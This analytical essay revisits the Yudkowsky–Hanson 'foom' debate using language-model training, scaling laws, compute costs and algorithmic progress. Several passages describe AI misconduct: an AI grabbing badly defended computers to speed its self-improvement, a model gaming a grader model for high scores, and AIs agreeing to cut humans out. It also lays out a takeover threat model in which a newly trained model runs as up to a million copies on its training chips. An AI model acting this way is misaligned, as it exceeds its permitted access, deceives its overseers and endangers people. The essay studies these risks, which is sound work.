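Large language models are a better test than Go because a single trained network can deal with thousands of subjects. Each model learns by predicting text. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program then adjusts the network to reduce the average of

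−log(probability given to the token that actually came next)

over an enormous number of passages. Nearly all these models use the transformer, a design from 2017 in which the network works out how much each earlier token matters for predicting the next one.

nanoGPT, a teaching version of this method by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines the model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more. It relies on large software libraries, and the big companies' code is much longer, but those 600 lines contain the main idea. After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under Yudkowsky's post on AlphaGo Zero that much of it applied again. An off-the-shelf transformer with plenty of computing power was beating many specialised programs, often after seeing only a few examples of a task.

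But those 600 lines produce gibberish until the network is trained on text. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, most of them written by people, and stored what it learned in 175 billion adjustable numbers. These take up about 350 gigabytes, millions of times more than the program. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn scored the debate's predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* and pointed out how much work goes into choosing the text. Developers have to decide, for instance, how much of it should be computer code and how much should be in languages other than English. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model lists 18 people for data, more than it lists for architecture.

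Hanson had said that a machine would not get far unless it could absorb large parts of what humanity already knew, and language models fit that claim closely. But Yudkowsky had challenged him to show that there was no "master trick" for acquiring such knowledge, and training a network to predict text looks very much like such a trick.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson imagined this combination. At Jane Street, Yudkowsky described an already clever AI that becomes more powerful by reading the internet, whereas language models became clever by reading it. Hanson had looked to Cyc, whose facts were typed in by hand. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* who disputes 1a3orn's scoring thinks Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't work at all, because each skill would need its own engineering.

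Hanson's test is inconclusive because the result depends on whether one applies it to the program or to the trained network. The program is simple and very general, as Yudkowsky would have hoped, but the trained network is enormously complicated, and nobody knows how to reduce it to a short set of principles.

It is also unclear how much training text a better design would need. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words before becoming a teenager, and GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens. The comparison is rough, since children also learn from their senses and start with a brain shaped by evolution. Still, it suggests that more efficient ways to learn exist, so some of Yudkowsky's missing insights may remain to be found, although even a child learns mostly from other people.

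### Learning from answers a computer can check

Training a model only to predict human writing does little to make it write better than people do. This limit isn't strict, because predicting the results in a physics paper is easier with some knowledge of physics as well as of how physicists write. But existing text doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found yet.

Developers went further by adding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and each attempt gets a score:

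(its mark − the group's average mark) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training then makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained this way without showing it any worked human solutions at that stage. The model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

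R1-Zero's name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but it started from a network already trained on a vast amount of human text. Under the formula, if all 16 attempts are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. A network with random settings would practically never write a correct solution. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will get at least one right answer in 64 attempts almost half the time, which is enough to start improving. Go doesn't have this problem, because one side wins every game however badly both play, so a program can learn from its first game against itself. A mathematics program must first be good enough to succeed occasionally, and so far it has usually reached that level by training on human text.

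DeepMind combined the two approaches in AlphaProof, which joined a language model to an AlphaZero-style search and wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them line by line. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People had already solved those problems, so the result showed skill but did not add new mathematics.

By 2026 AI systems were finding proofs that people had tried and failed to find. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. It shows that, in the equations of fluid flow, a smooth outside force can lead to infinite speeds in a finite time.

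Credit for the result is in dispute. *anaguma's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on the problem for a year with help from AI models. They had already released computer-checked proofs of related results. Buckmaster worried that OpenAI had trained its model on the drafts they had put into its coding tool. OpenAI denies seeing their work and says that Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced the model.

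The dispute matters for Hanson and Yudkowsky's question as well as for who gets the credit. If OpenAI's model used the mathematicians' method, its result depended more on human content than the headline suggests. A proof checker can't show where the idea came from, only that the proof is correct.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, the AlphaGo Zero result applies only partly to mathematics. A program can surpass the people it learned from when its work can be checked quickly and reliably. But AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without any human knowledge of Go beyond the rules, whereas the systems of 2026 had learned the language, definitions and known theorems of mathematics from human writing.

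The proofs also don't show that the systems have the compact general core that Yudkowsky believed in. In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he considered a machine that proves the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. He thought it might do this by memorising many fairly shallow patterns from self-play and searching deeply, without understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his theory.

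### Does this carry over to work that nothing can check automatically?

AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games per second during its three days of training, and each game had a definite result. A company that tries a new strategy may wait years to learn whether it worked, and even then may not know why. A drug trial gives a clearer answer but also takes years. Faster thinking does little to shorten either wait. In 2017, Yudkowsky expected Hanson to fall back on a similar argument.

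Much work falls in between. A programmer can test software in seconds, but the tests don't show whether it is what the customer wanted. Developers can get plenty of feedback on a model's essays or business plans by using a second model to grade them, but the first model may learn to get high grades without doing the job well, much as one of Eurisko's rules gained a high score by taking credit for other rules' discoveries.

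StarCraft II and Dota 2 are messier than Go, and players see only part of the map, but the result is still determined automatically. DeepMind's StarCraft program began by imitating recorded human games. OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing itself, although its engineers designed a detailed scoring system to guide it and scripted some of its choices. 1a3orn is therefore wrong to say that the programs that mastered these games both needed human data to get started. A program can sometimes learn a messier game without human examples, but people may then have to supply their knowledge in another way.

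Yudkowsky had a reason to expect skills to carry over from checkable work to other work. He told Ngo that nobody could train a machine to drive red cars very well without it also being able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. He believed that proving theorems and dealing with the world also have more in common than people realise. If he is right, a model that becomes superhuman at mathematics should also become much better at unchecked work. It may not improve there if it has mostly learned patterns specific to proofs, as he allowed in the ABC case. The proofs of 2026 are consistent with either possibility. It would be stronger evidence for his view if a model trained only on checkable problems then outperformed experienced people at something like running a company.

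### What did they predict, and what did people read into it later?

In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own view was. Systems that generalise had needed less architectural complexity than he expected, and they had improved quickly with more computing power. He told Ngo that Hanson hadn't thought something like GPT-3 should exist, because Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many domains. He recalled arguing that people design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", a part of the brain specialised for designing cars.

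1a3orn searched Hanson and Yudkowsky's e-book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find that argument. Yudkowsky had said in the e-book that an AI would need a broad mind to match people at a job such as biology research, and that it could then learn many other jobs. He was predicting how broad the AI's abilities would be, not that its design would be simple. 1a3orn notes that rockets also depend on a few basic insights and are still complicated machines.

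| What they said in the debate | How people read it later | How well the two match |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: roughly ten major insights are missing | He predicted that simple designs would generalise widely | Partly; few insights need not mean a simple design |
| Yudkowsky: human-like work in one field needs a mind that can learn others | GPT-3's range confirms it | Partly; GPT-3 was broad but could not do a biologist's job |
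| Hanson: raw data and the right architecture alone won't give human-level intelligence | AlphaGo Zero refutes him | Poorly; he meant general intelligence, not Go |
| Hanson: superintelligence will rely mainly on vast content and computing power | Language models confirm it | Well, though he had favoured hand-typed knowledge |
| Hanson: if knowledge matters as much as Lenat thought, serious projects will import Cyc's | Cyc's failure refutes his whole view of content | Partly; he was wrong about Cyc, but knowledge did matter |

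Hanson made his remark about content and computing power in 2011, when he also mentioned the Google researcher Peter Norvig's view that massive data beats elegant theories. Of everything in the table, Hanson's remark comes closest to describing how language models turned out. On the importance of human content, 1a3orn thought that Hanson might deserve a slight edge if language models matter more for general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, but that neither man had been clear enough to claim victory. One commenter sided with Hanson outright, because the most useful systems of 2023 relied so heavily on imitating human experts. By 2026 that reason had weakened in mathematics, though those systems had still learned from human writing first.

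Yudkowsky also conceded in 2021 that if systems could get better just by growing, they might reach human level or somewhat above it without recursive self-improvement and stay there for a while before any foom began. This path is more gradual than the one he had defended in 2008, so evidence for simple architectures is not automatically evidence for foom. He was cautious about GPT-3 too, calling it a complicated story because so much of what it did seemed to depend on memorised, shallow patterns.

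Hanson has not answered the "further than me" claim directly. He came closest in *Foom Update*, a May 2022 post, where he granted that the new systems suggest "a substantial influence of architecture" on performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He did not think they made foom more likely, because they had done almost nothing to improve themselves and the best were only a little ahead of the second and third best. The first reason is weaker now that AI does a growing share of AI research. The second has less to do with architecture than with how quickly competitors catch up.

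In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander judged Hanson's position less relevant than in 2008, because machine learning had progressed much faster than brain emulation. This counts against Hanson's bet on emulations but not against his view of content. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) still cites AlphaGo Zero on MIRI's behalf, as an example of how briefly an AI may stay at the level of the best humans. The example supports that claim for Go, but it does not show that a general AI could reach that level without human knowledge.

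Hanson still put the chance of foom at much less than 1% in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023). He argued that foom would require an advance that comes in one big lump, improves a broad range of abilities and stays secret within one project for a long time, and that each of these is rare. Language models have improved a broad range of abilities. They are harder to describe as one big lump, because much of the improvement came from training larger networks on more text, with far more computing power than a basement project would have.

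## What did very large training runs do to the basement?

In 2008 neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky expected computing power to decide who could build advanced AI. In a comment on Hanson's post *Whither Manufacturing?*, Yudkowsky guessed that a mind roughly as formidable as a person's could run on an ordinary desktop computer, maybe even one from 1996. He thought evolution had designed the brain rather badly. Neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second, and he expected this slowness to force the brain to compute in wasteful ways. He called this guess a very rough estimate with no real numbers behind it.

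Yudkowsky was responding to Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose forecasts did rest on hardware. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted that a supercomputer would match it before 2010 and a personal computer by 2030. Yudkowsky granted that Moravec had been about right on the growth of computing power but suspected that his estimate for the brain was too high.

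Supercomputers became fast enough on schedule. The fastest one in 2008 performed about a hundred times as many operations a second as Moravec thought a brain needed, but nobody knew how to make it think. Moravec later raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion operations a second and expected cheap machines of that speed in the 2020s. His date was about right, but he was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, and training one has turned out to take far more.

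Yudkowsky did think hardware could matter a great deal once somebody had the right program. In "Hard Takeoff", one of his 2008 posts, he imagined an AI on a thousand processors that improves itself so slowly that its planned changes will take fifty years. Then it takes over thousands of badly defended computers, or rents them. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times faster at improving itself, each later improvement would be worth more because it would run on all the new machines. He compared this to a pile of uranium, which can start a chain reaction when someone simply adds more. Spare computing power that a new AI method could use at once is called a hardware overhang.

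Yudkowsky had little patience with people who wanted to start from the hardware. "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", his post of 7 December, lists plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to estimate how many operations a brain performs each second, raise enough venture capital to buy a supercomputer that matches it, and run the best available neural network. He compared such plans to hitting the problem with a really big rock. He accepted that copying a brain in detail, or evolving a mind on an enormous computer, would work eventually, but he didn't say the same of running a neural network on a supercomputer. When an acquaintance asked whether he used neural networks, he answered "emphatically not".

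Of the plans on his list, this one came closest to what happened. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from one fairly simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data. But he also calls that process less interpretable than traditional software. Yudkowsky's post has held up better on this point, because he warned that people who don't know how their AI works can't predict that it will turn out well.

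Hanson did not forecast large training runs either. He mentioned in passing that computing was becoming less local again after the age of the personal computer, and explained that big plants are often cheaper because a machine's output grows with its volume while its cost grows with its surface area. He didn't apply this to AI. In "Wrapping Up", he pictured many AI developers with paying customers, common standards and shared content. That picture didn't require any of them to spend a hundred million dollars on training one program.

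### From a bedroom to a data centre

The neural networks that changed the field started out on modest hardware. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student at the University of Toronto, built a network called AlexNet with Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky trained it to label photographs, using 1.2 million examples and two graphics cards made for video games, in his bedroom at his parents' house. The training took five or six days. In that year's ImageNet competition, the right label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

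So a few people with a good idea and cheap hardware did briefly overtake everyone else at an important task. They published the method, and other researchers found that larger networks did even better.

| Model | Year | Operations used in training | Cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | about 5 × 10¹⁷ | two cards at about $500 each |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | a few million dollars |
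| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | more than $100 million |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | under 10²⁶ | a few tens of millions of dollars |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about $500 million |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | 2026 | under 10²⁶ | not published |

The operation counts for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, because the models' developers did not publish them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the writer of a note quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic also told the writer that its future models would be much bigger.

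The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet would have needed about 10,000 years to train GPT-3, even if the network had fitted in their memory, and more than three million years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. These comparisons show why nobody could have repeated the leading results of the 2020s at home with the methods of the day. They don't refute Yudkowsky's guess about the desktop, because he was talking about running a well-designed mind, not training a badly designed one.

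### What did more computing power buy?

Researchers would hardly have spent this much without some way to predict the result. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist working with OpenAI, and nine co-authors published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained many language models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted the next token of text. Over a range of more than a millionfold in computing power, the error followed a simple rule:

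error ∝ (training operations)^−0.05

Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so the error falls by 11%. The rule holds only if developers choose the network's size well and have enough text. OpenAI's researchers concluded that most of any extra computing power should go into a bigger network. OpenAI followed that advice with GPT-3, which came out a few months later.

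In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the error with a formula that treats the network and the text separately:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. 1.69 is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, since it uses roughly six multiplications and additions per parameter for each token.

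Suppose OpenAI had spent GPT-3's computing power on a smaller network and more text. The formula gives the following errors, with two larger runs for comparison:

| Run | Parameters (N) | Tokens (D) | Operations | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 2.00 |
| Smaller network, more text | 50 billion | 1.05 trillion | 3.15 × 10²³ | 1.96 |
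| Ten times the operations | 158 billion | 3.3 trillion | 3.15 × 10²⁴ | 1.88 |
| A hundred times the operations | 500 billion | 10.5 trillion | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 1.83 |

The second run has a lower error than the first and uses no more compute. After that, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by 0.08 and the next by less than 0.06. Much of the total error can't be removed, so these gains are larger than they look. Measured from the floor of 1.69, the last run has less than half of GPT-3's remaining error. This removable error includes failures to predict the harder things a model can learn from text, such as the next step of an argument.

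The laws gave developers a way to forecast results, which the plan in Yudkowsky's post had lacked. A company could train a series of small models, draw the curve and estimate the error of a run costing a hundred times as much before paying for it. But the curve predicted only the error, so nobody could tell from it at what point a model would write working software or prove a theorem. When OpenAI published its own error curve in November 2026, Yudkowsky wrote in a post that no one on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where on it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

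### Why a nonprofit came to need billions

Very large training runs changed OpenAI, which began as a small laboratory. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and others founded it as a nonprofit in December 2015, and its first researchers worked in Brockman's apartment. Backers pledged $1 billion, but by OpenAI's account it received about $130 million in donations.

The founders had expected a good salary budget and freedom to publish to attract the best researchers, and this largely worked. Computing power became the problem. OpenAI later wrote that by 2017 its leaders had concluded that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Its own projects supported this conclusion. In 2018 its program for the video game Dota 2 was training on 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips, and it kept improving as OpenAI added more. That year OpenAI also calculated that the computing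 power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since AlexNet.

No charity could keep up with such growth for long. GPT-4's training alone would have used up most of what OpenAI's donors ever gave. Musk, who had left the board in February 2018, wrote to the others that December that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company under the nonprofit's control that could take investors' money. It capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times what they put in. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and built the computer cluster on which OpenAI trained GPT-3. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a more conventional one without the cap. The nonprofit kept control and a stake of about a quarter.

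DeepMind had made much the same choice when it sold itself to Google. Vicarious and Numenta kept to methods that needed less hardware, and fell behind.

The sums have kept rising since. Josh You reports for Epoch AI in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year.

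### Algorithms improved too

Better methods have contributed a large share of the progress so far, alongside greater amounts of computation. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), a study from OpenAI, found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's performance with 44 times less computation than Krizhevsky had used. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply. If a dollar buys ten times as many operations and each result takes a tenth as many, a dollar buys a hundred times as many results.

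Language models have improved even faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 700-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. This figure leaves out anything that makes a model more useful without making it better at predicting text.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure useful ability more directly. A single test is a poor measure over several years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. The researchers therefore collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests and fitted them to one scale, on which each model has an ability and each test a difficulty. They then assumed that

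ability = k × log(training operations) + b

Here b stands for the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within each of three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in a family were built with the same methods and differ mainly in computing power, so differences in their ability show the effect of computing power. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year it took about a sixth as much computation to reach a given level of ability as the year before.

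That estimate is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models alone imply a fourfold gain and the LLaMA 3.1 models a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The central estimate rises to ninefold if one follows the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable ones. Still, the leading models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, and by the central estimate better methods account for 0.3 of those units. Algorithms therefore contributed about as much as computing power, or slightly more.

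In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that only a stupid algorithm needs vastly more computing power for each modest step forward, and he saw no sign of such poor returns in the evolution of human intelligence. By this formula, language models do behave like his stupid algorithm on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, since every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same 0.39 units. But the researchers also linked their scale to the length of the tasks that models can finish, measured by how long the tasks take people. By that conversion, 0.39 units means tasks about four times as long, so the returns look decent when measured by task length.

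In December 2026 Kaplan, by then Anthropic's chief science officer, went further than Ho and colleagues had. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the most capable anywhere, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. Outsiders had generally overestimated these figures. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning and the other training that follows the first stage of predicting text.

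Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's evidence. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model, but scored 137 to o3's 149, because o3 had received much more reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly concludes from OpenAI's curve that nearly all of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 must have come from later training and from models that reason at length before they answer, since GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier.

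The first stage has since become important again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a note for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the error of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the error on a small sample of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of the measurement. The measurements also don't separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

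Kaplan's word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about Kaplan's figures, points out that the strongest Claude models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. He guesses that one of them used about three times that many.

### Does this bring the basement back?

Even if better methods accounted for most of the progress, a small team with a brilliant method would still struggle to carry out a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is small only by the standards of 2026. The run would occupy 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, for nearly four months. The chips would draw about 35 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. At $2 an hour for each chip, the run would cost about $140 million.

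That is less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. The rest went to serving customers, training other models and running experiments. Experiments matter so much because researchers can't find out which of their ideas work without computers, as Tadepalli (2026) describes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Algorithmic progress therefore takes hardware too, and the companies that found the best methods were also the ones that could afford to test the most.

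Many of the methods also work only at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that an innovation may bring little benefit, or even do harm, in a small training run and become valuable in larger ones. In an example from the 2020 scaling-law paper, an older kind of network predicted the first words of a passage about as well as a transformer, but fell behind on long passages, where a larger model has more to gain. A team in a basement could have tried the transformer at a small scale and missed most of its advantage.

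These gains also partly fit Hanson's expectations. In "Wrapping Up" he imagined twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness. Together they would improve it about a millionfold, which he still thought was nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world. He asked what evidence there was for such a dense series of insights. The 700-fold gain since GPT-2 is between nine and ten doublings in seven years, which seems to be more than he expected. But thousands of researchers in many organisations produced it, with a few large ideas and many small ones.

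A comparison with the brain gives Yudkowsky's view some support. By Moravec's later estimate, a brain performs about 6 × 10²² operations in its first twenty years. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations uses some 1,600 times as many. That ratio could be far off, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand or more and a baby starts with what evolution has built in. But a child also learns a language from far fewer words than such a model, and both comparisons suggest that learning can be much more efficient. The program Yudkowsky imagined for a desktop may therefore be possible, though nobody has found it.

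### What is left of the picture?

The small budget and modest hardware of the basement scenario are no longer enough to be the first to reach a new level of AI ability, but the cost of matching a level someone else has already reached falls quickly.

Very large training runs have also made AI projects harder to hide, though this change is less complete. A company that wants tens of thousands of chips must deal with chip makers, electricity suppliers and lenders, who will all know that it exists. It can much more easily hide what its newest model can do. The number of operations used in training is also becoming a worse guide to a model's abilities. California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, applies its rules for frontier models only above 10²⁶ operations. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), points out that some very capable models could now fall below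 this threshold. Anthropic had proposed in June 2026 to lower it to 10²⁵.

The same problem affects plans for international agreements. backslashN notes that one proposal would let everyone publish their algorithms, on the theory that inspectors could watch every computer cluster large enough to use them. The fewer operations a dangerous model needs, the more clusters the inspectors have to watch. A government could hide 25,000 chips far more easily than a gigawatt data centre, but someone working in a real basement couldn't hide either.

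Large training runs are much weaker evidence about how fast a takeoff would be. For now, they do rule out Yudkowsky's seed AI that rewrites its own code and is smarter the same day, because a large neural network takes months to train from the beginning. But the three Sonnet models improved noticeably while their first stage of training hardly changed, so an AI that found better methods for the later stages would not have to wait for a new giant run each time.

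The hardware overhang has grown as well. Yudkowsky's AI had to steal or rent extra computers, while a model trained in a large data centre can run from the start on the chips that trained it. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 200 billion operations. The 25,000 chips that trained it could then produce 50 million tokens a second, enough for a million copies that each write 50 tokens a second. Chips are usually less efficient at generating text than at training, so 100,000 copies may be more realistic. Either number would be a very large research staff, available on the day training ended. How much that staff could achieve without more chips for its experiments is a question about AI research in general.

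Yudkowsky's reason for worrying about AI that nobody understands applies to a data centre as much as to a desktop. A bigger budget pays for more testing, but it has not made neural networks easy to understand.

Even with large training runs, a few people with the right ideas remained important. Eight researchers at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Ten people wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper, and within about a year four of them had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

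## Could one team keep its gains to itself?

A clever method gives a team a lasting lead only if no other team can get hold of it. Knowledge can leave with the people who have it, as when four of the researchers who wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper took what they knew to a new competitor within about a year. Hanson's imaginary company UberTool would have to prevent any such leak while it improved its own tools in private, until it could dominate most industries. Its tools form a loop in which A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A, and the company plans to push them through a burst of mutual improvement.

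Hanson thought such loops were common and their bursts usually ran out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had been big enough to change the growth rate of the world economy. He also knew of a real team that had nearly tried UberTool's plan.

In 1962 Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute proposed using computers to make people better at thinking, and especially at building the next set of computer tools. His team spent years on this. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, linked text, email and video conferencing, long before most people had seen a computer. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

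Hanson granted that Engelbart had never talked of taking over the world. But he thought that if a head start on tools that improve tools could ever let a small group pull ahead, Engelbart's group should have done it. Yet the group wasn't even unusually good at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights, which build up among a large community of makers and users.

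### Why Engelbart's loop was weak

Yudkowsky first wondered how anyone could take over the world with a mouse. He took the comparison more seriously after reading part of Engelbart's 1962 paper, but answered that the loop had been too weak because the brains in it stayed the same.

He thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of their own thinking people can see. Suppose Engelbart expects cutting and pasting to make a writer 20% more productive, but struggling with the typewriter accounts for only a tenth as much of the work as he believes. The real gain is then 2%. Most of the work is finding good sentences and good arguments, which a word processor doesn't help with.

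Yudkowsky described the strength of such a loop with a number from nuclear physics, k, which here means how many further improvements each improvement brings about on average. If k is above 1, the gains feed on themselves. If it is below 1, they die away, and the total comes to 1/(1 − k) times the original gain. In one of his examples, a 50% boost to productivity leads to another 10% and then another 1%:

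1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67

Even a team that becomes two-thirds more productive can't beat a world with a thousand times as many people. Engelbart's team also relied on the rest of the world for most of its progress. If a company produces only 1% of the technical progress it uses, a private method that makes its engineers 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only half a percent.

Yudkowsky made an exception for a tool that is itself a mind. It could take over more and more of the work that outside engineers do, so a growing share of progress would happen inside the loop. His account fits Engelbart's failure well, but in giving it he also concedes a good deal to Hanson. If people still do the inventing, a small team with wonderful tools won't outrun everyone else, so the whole case for a local takeoff depends on machines doing the inventing. Hanson had already said he didn't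 see why AIs would build up an advantage more easily than human tool makers.

### What decides how far ahead the leader gets?

On 16 November Hanson asked readers to imagine several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed 15 factors that affect how much better the best product will be than the rest. Yudkowsky accepted all 15 but disagreed with Hanson about how AI would score on them.

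Hanson called one factor lumpy design. Suppose a product's quality depends on four big choices worth 25 points each, and every firm has an even chance of getting each one right. The average score is 50, but one firm in 16 gets all 100 points. If quality depends instead on 100 small choices worth a point each, the average is still 50, but only about one firm in 35 scores 60 or more. So one firm is much more likely to get far ahead in a field with a few decisive insights than in a field with many small ones.

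More competitors put the winner further above the average firm but bring the runner-up closer to the winner. If firms' scores are spread evenly at random between 0 and 100, the best of four firms will average 80 and the runner-up 60. With 19 firms, the best will average 95 and the runner-up 90.

Leaks also limit a lead, but how much depends on how long they take. A delay short enough to keep ordinary business rivals close may be far too long in a takeoff. If the leader improves by 10% every month and a rival can copy everything after six months, the leader stays 77% ahead. If the leader doubles its ability every month, the same delay leaves it 64 times as capable as its rival.

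Interdependence reduces the winner's lead because a firm that buys parts from others has to share its gains with them. Hanson also listed cumulative advantage, in which past wins help a firm win again. Yudkowsky focused mostly on cumulative advantage and on a factor he added, recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure what Yudkowsky meant by recursivity.

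Hanson expected information to leak more and more easily, as it had with farming and industry, partly through shared standards. Yudkowsky thought AI would reverse this trend.

### Could differently built AIs trade what they had learned?

Leaks and shared standards help a rival only if its AI can use what another AI has learned. Yudkowsky thought it mostly couldn't. He imagined two AIs that run the same program and see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds other ideas on it, so they soon think in different private languages. They could match their apple concepts because both saw the same apple, but they would have to work out the rest of a common language in the same way. This would be much harder for AIs that run different programs.

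Yudkowsky expected each AI to do its own learning, except for AIs of the same design that somebody had deliberately built to share what they learned. The state of AI in 2008 seemed to support him. A programmer could get a database of chess games, but not a package of chess understanding to plug into a new program.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument about improvements to an AI's code. To adapt a rival's improvement to its own design, an AI would have to understand what the improvement was for, which would require the ability to do AI research. But an AI with that ability should already be improving itself, so the takeoff would begin before there was a market in improvements.

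Hanson answered on 6 December in "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies nearly always start out in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam. Then people learn what works, the popular designs become standard, and anyone who sticks with an unusual one falls behind. He thought Yudkowsky was judging the field by its visionaries, who tend to choose incompatible designs, while commercial programmers try much harder to match standards and share code.

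In his argument about code, Yudkowsky also assumes that the AIs must do the trading themselves, but human researchers can read about another team's improvement and build it into their own system.

Yudkowsky's fallback argument was that even if AIs traded freely with one another, people would gain little, because nobody can install an improved algorithm in a human brain. He compared humanity to a country that nobody can invest in and that can't adopt any new technology. The AIs might then find it easy to agree to cut people out. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that they could hardly destroy humanity without endangering those institutions. If Yudkowsky was right about this, the spread of gains among AI companies is much less reassuring, since evenly matched AIs could still leave people behind.

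### Would nanotechnology free a project from the world economy?

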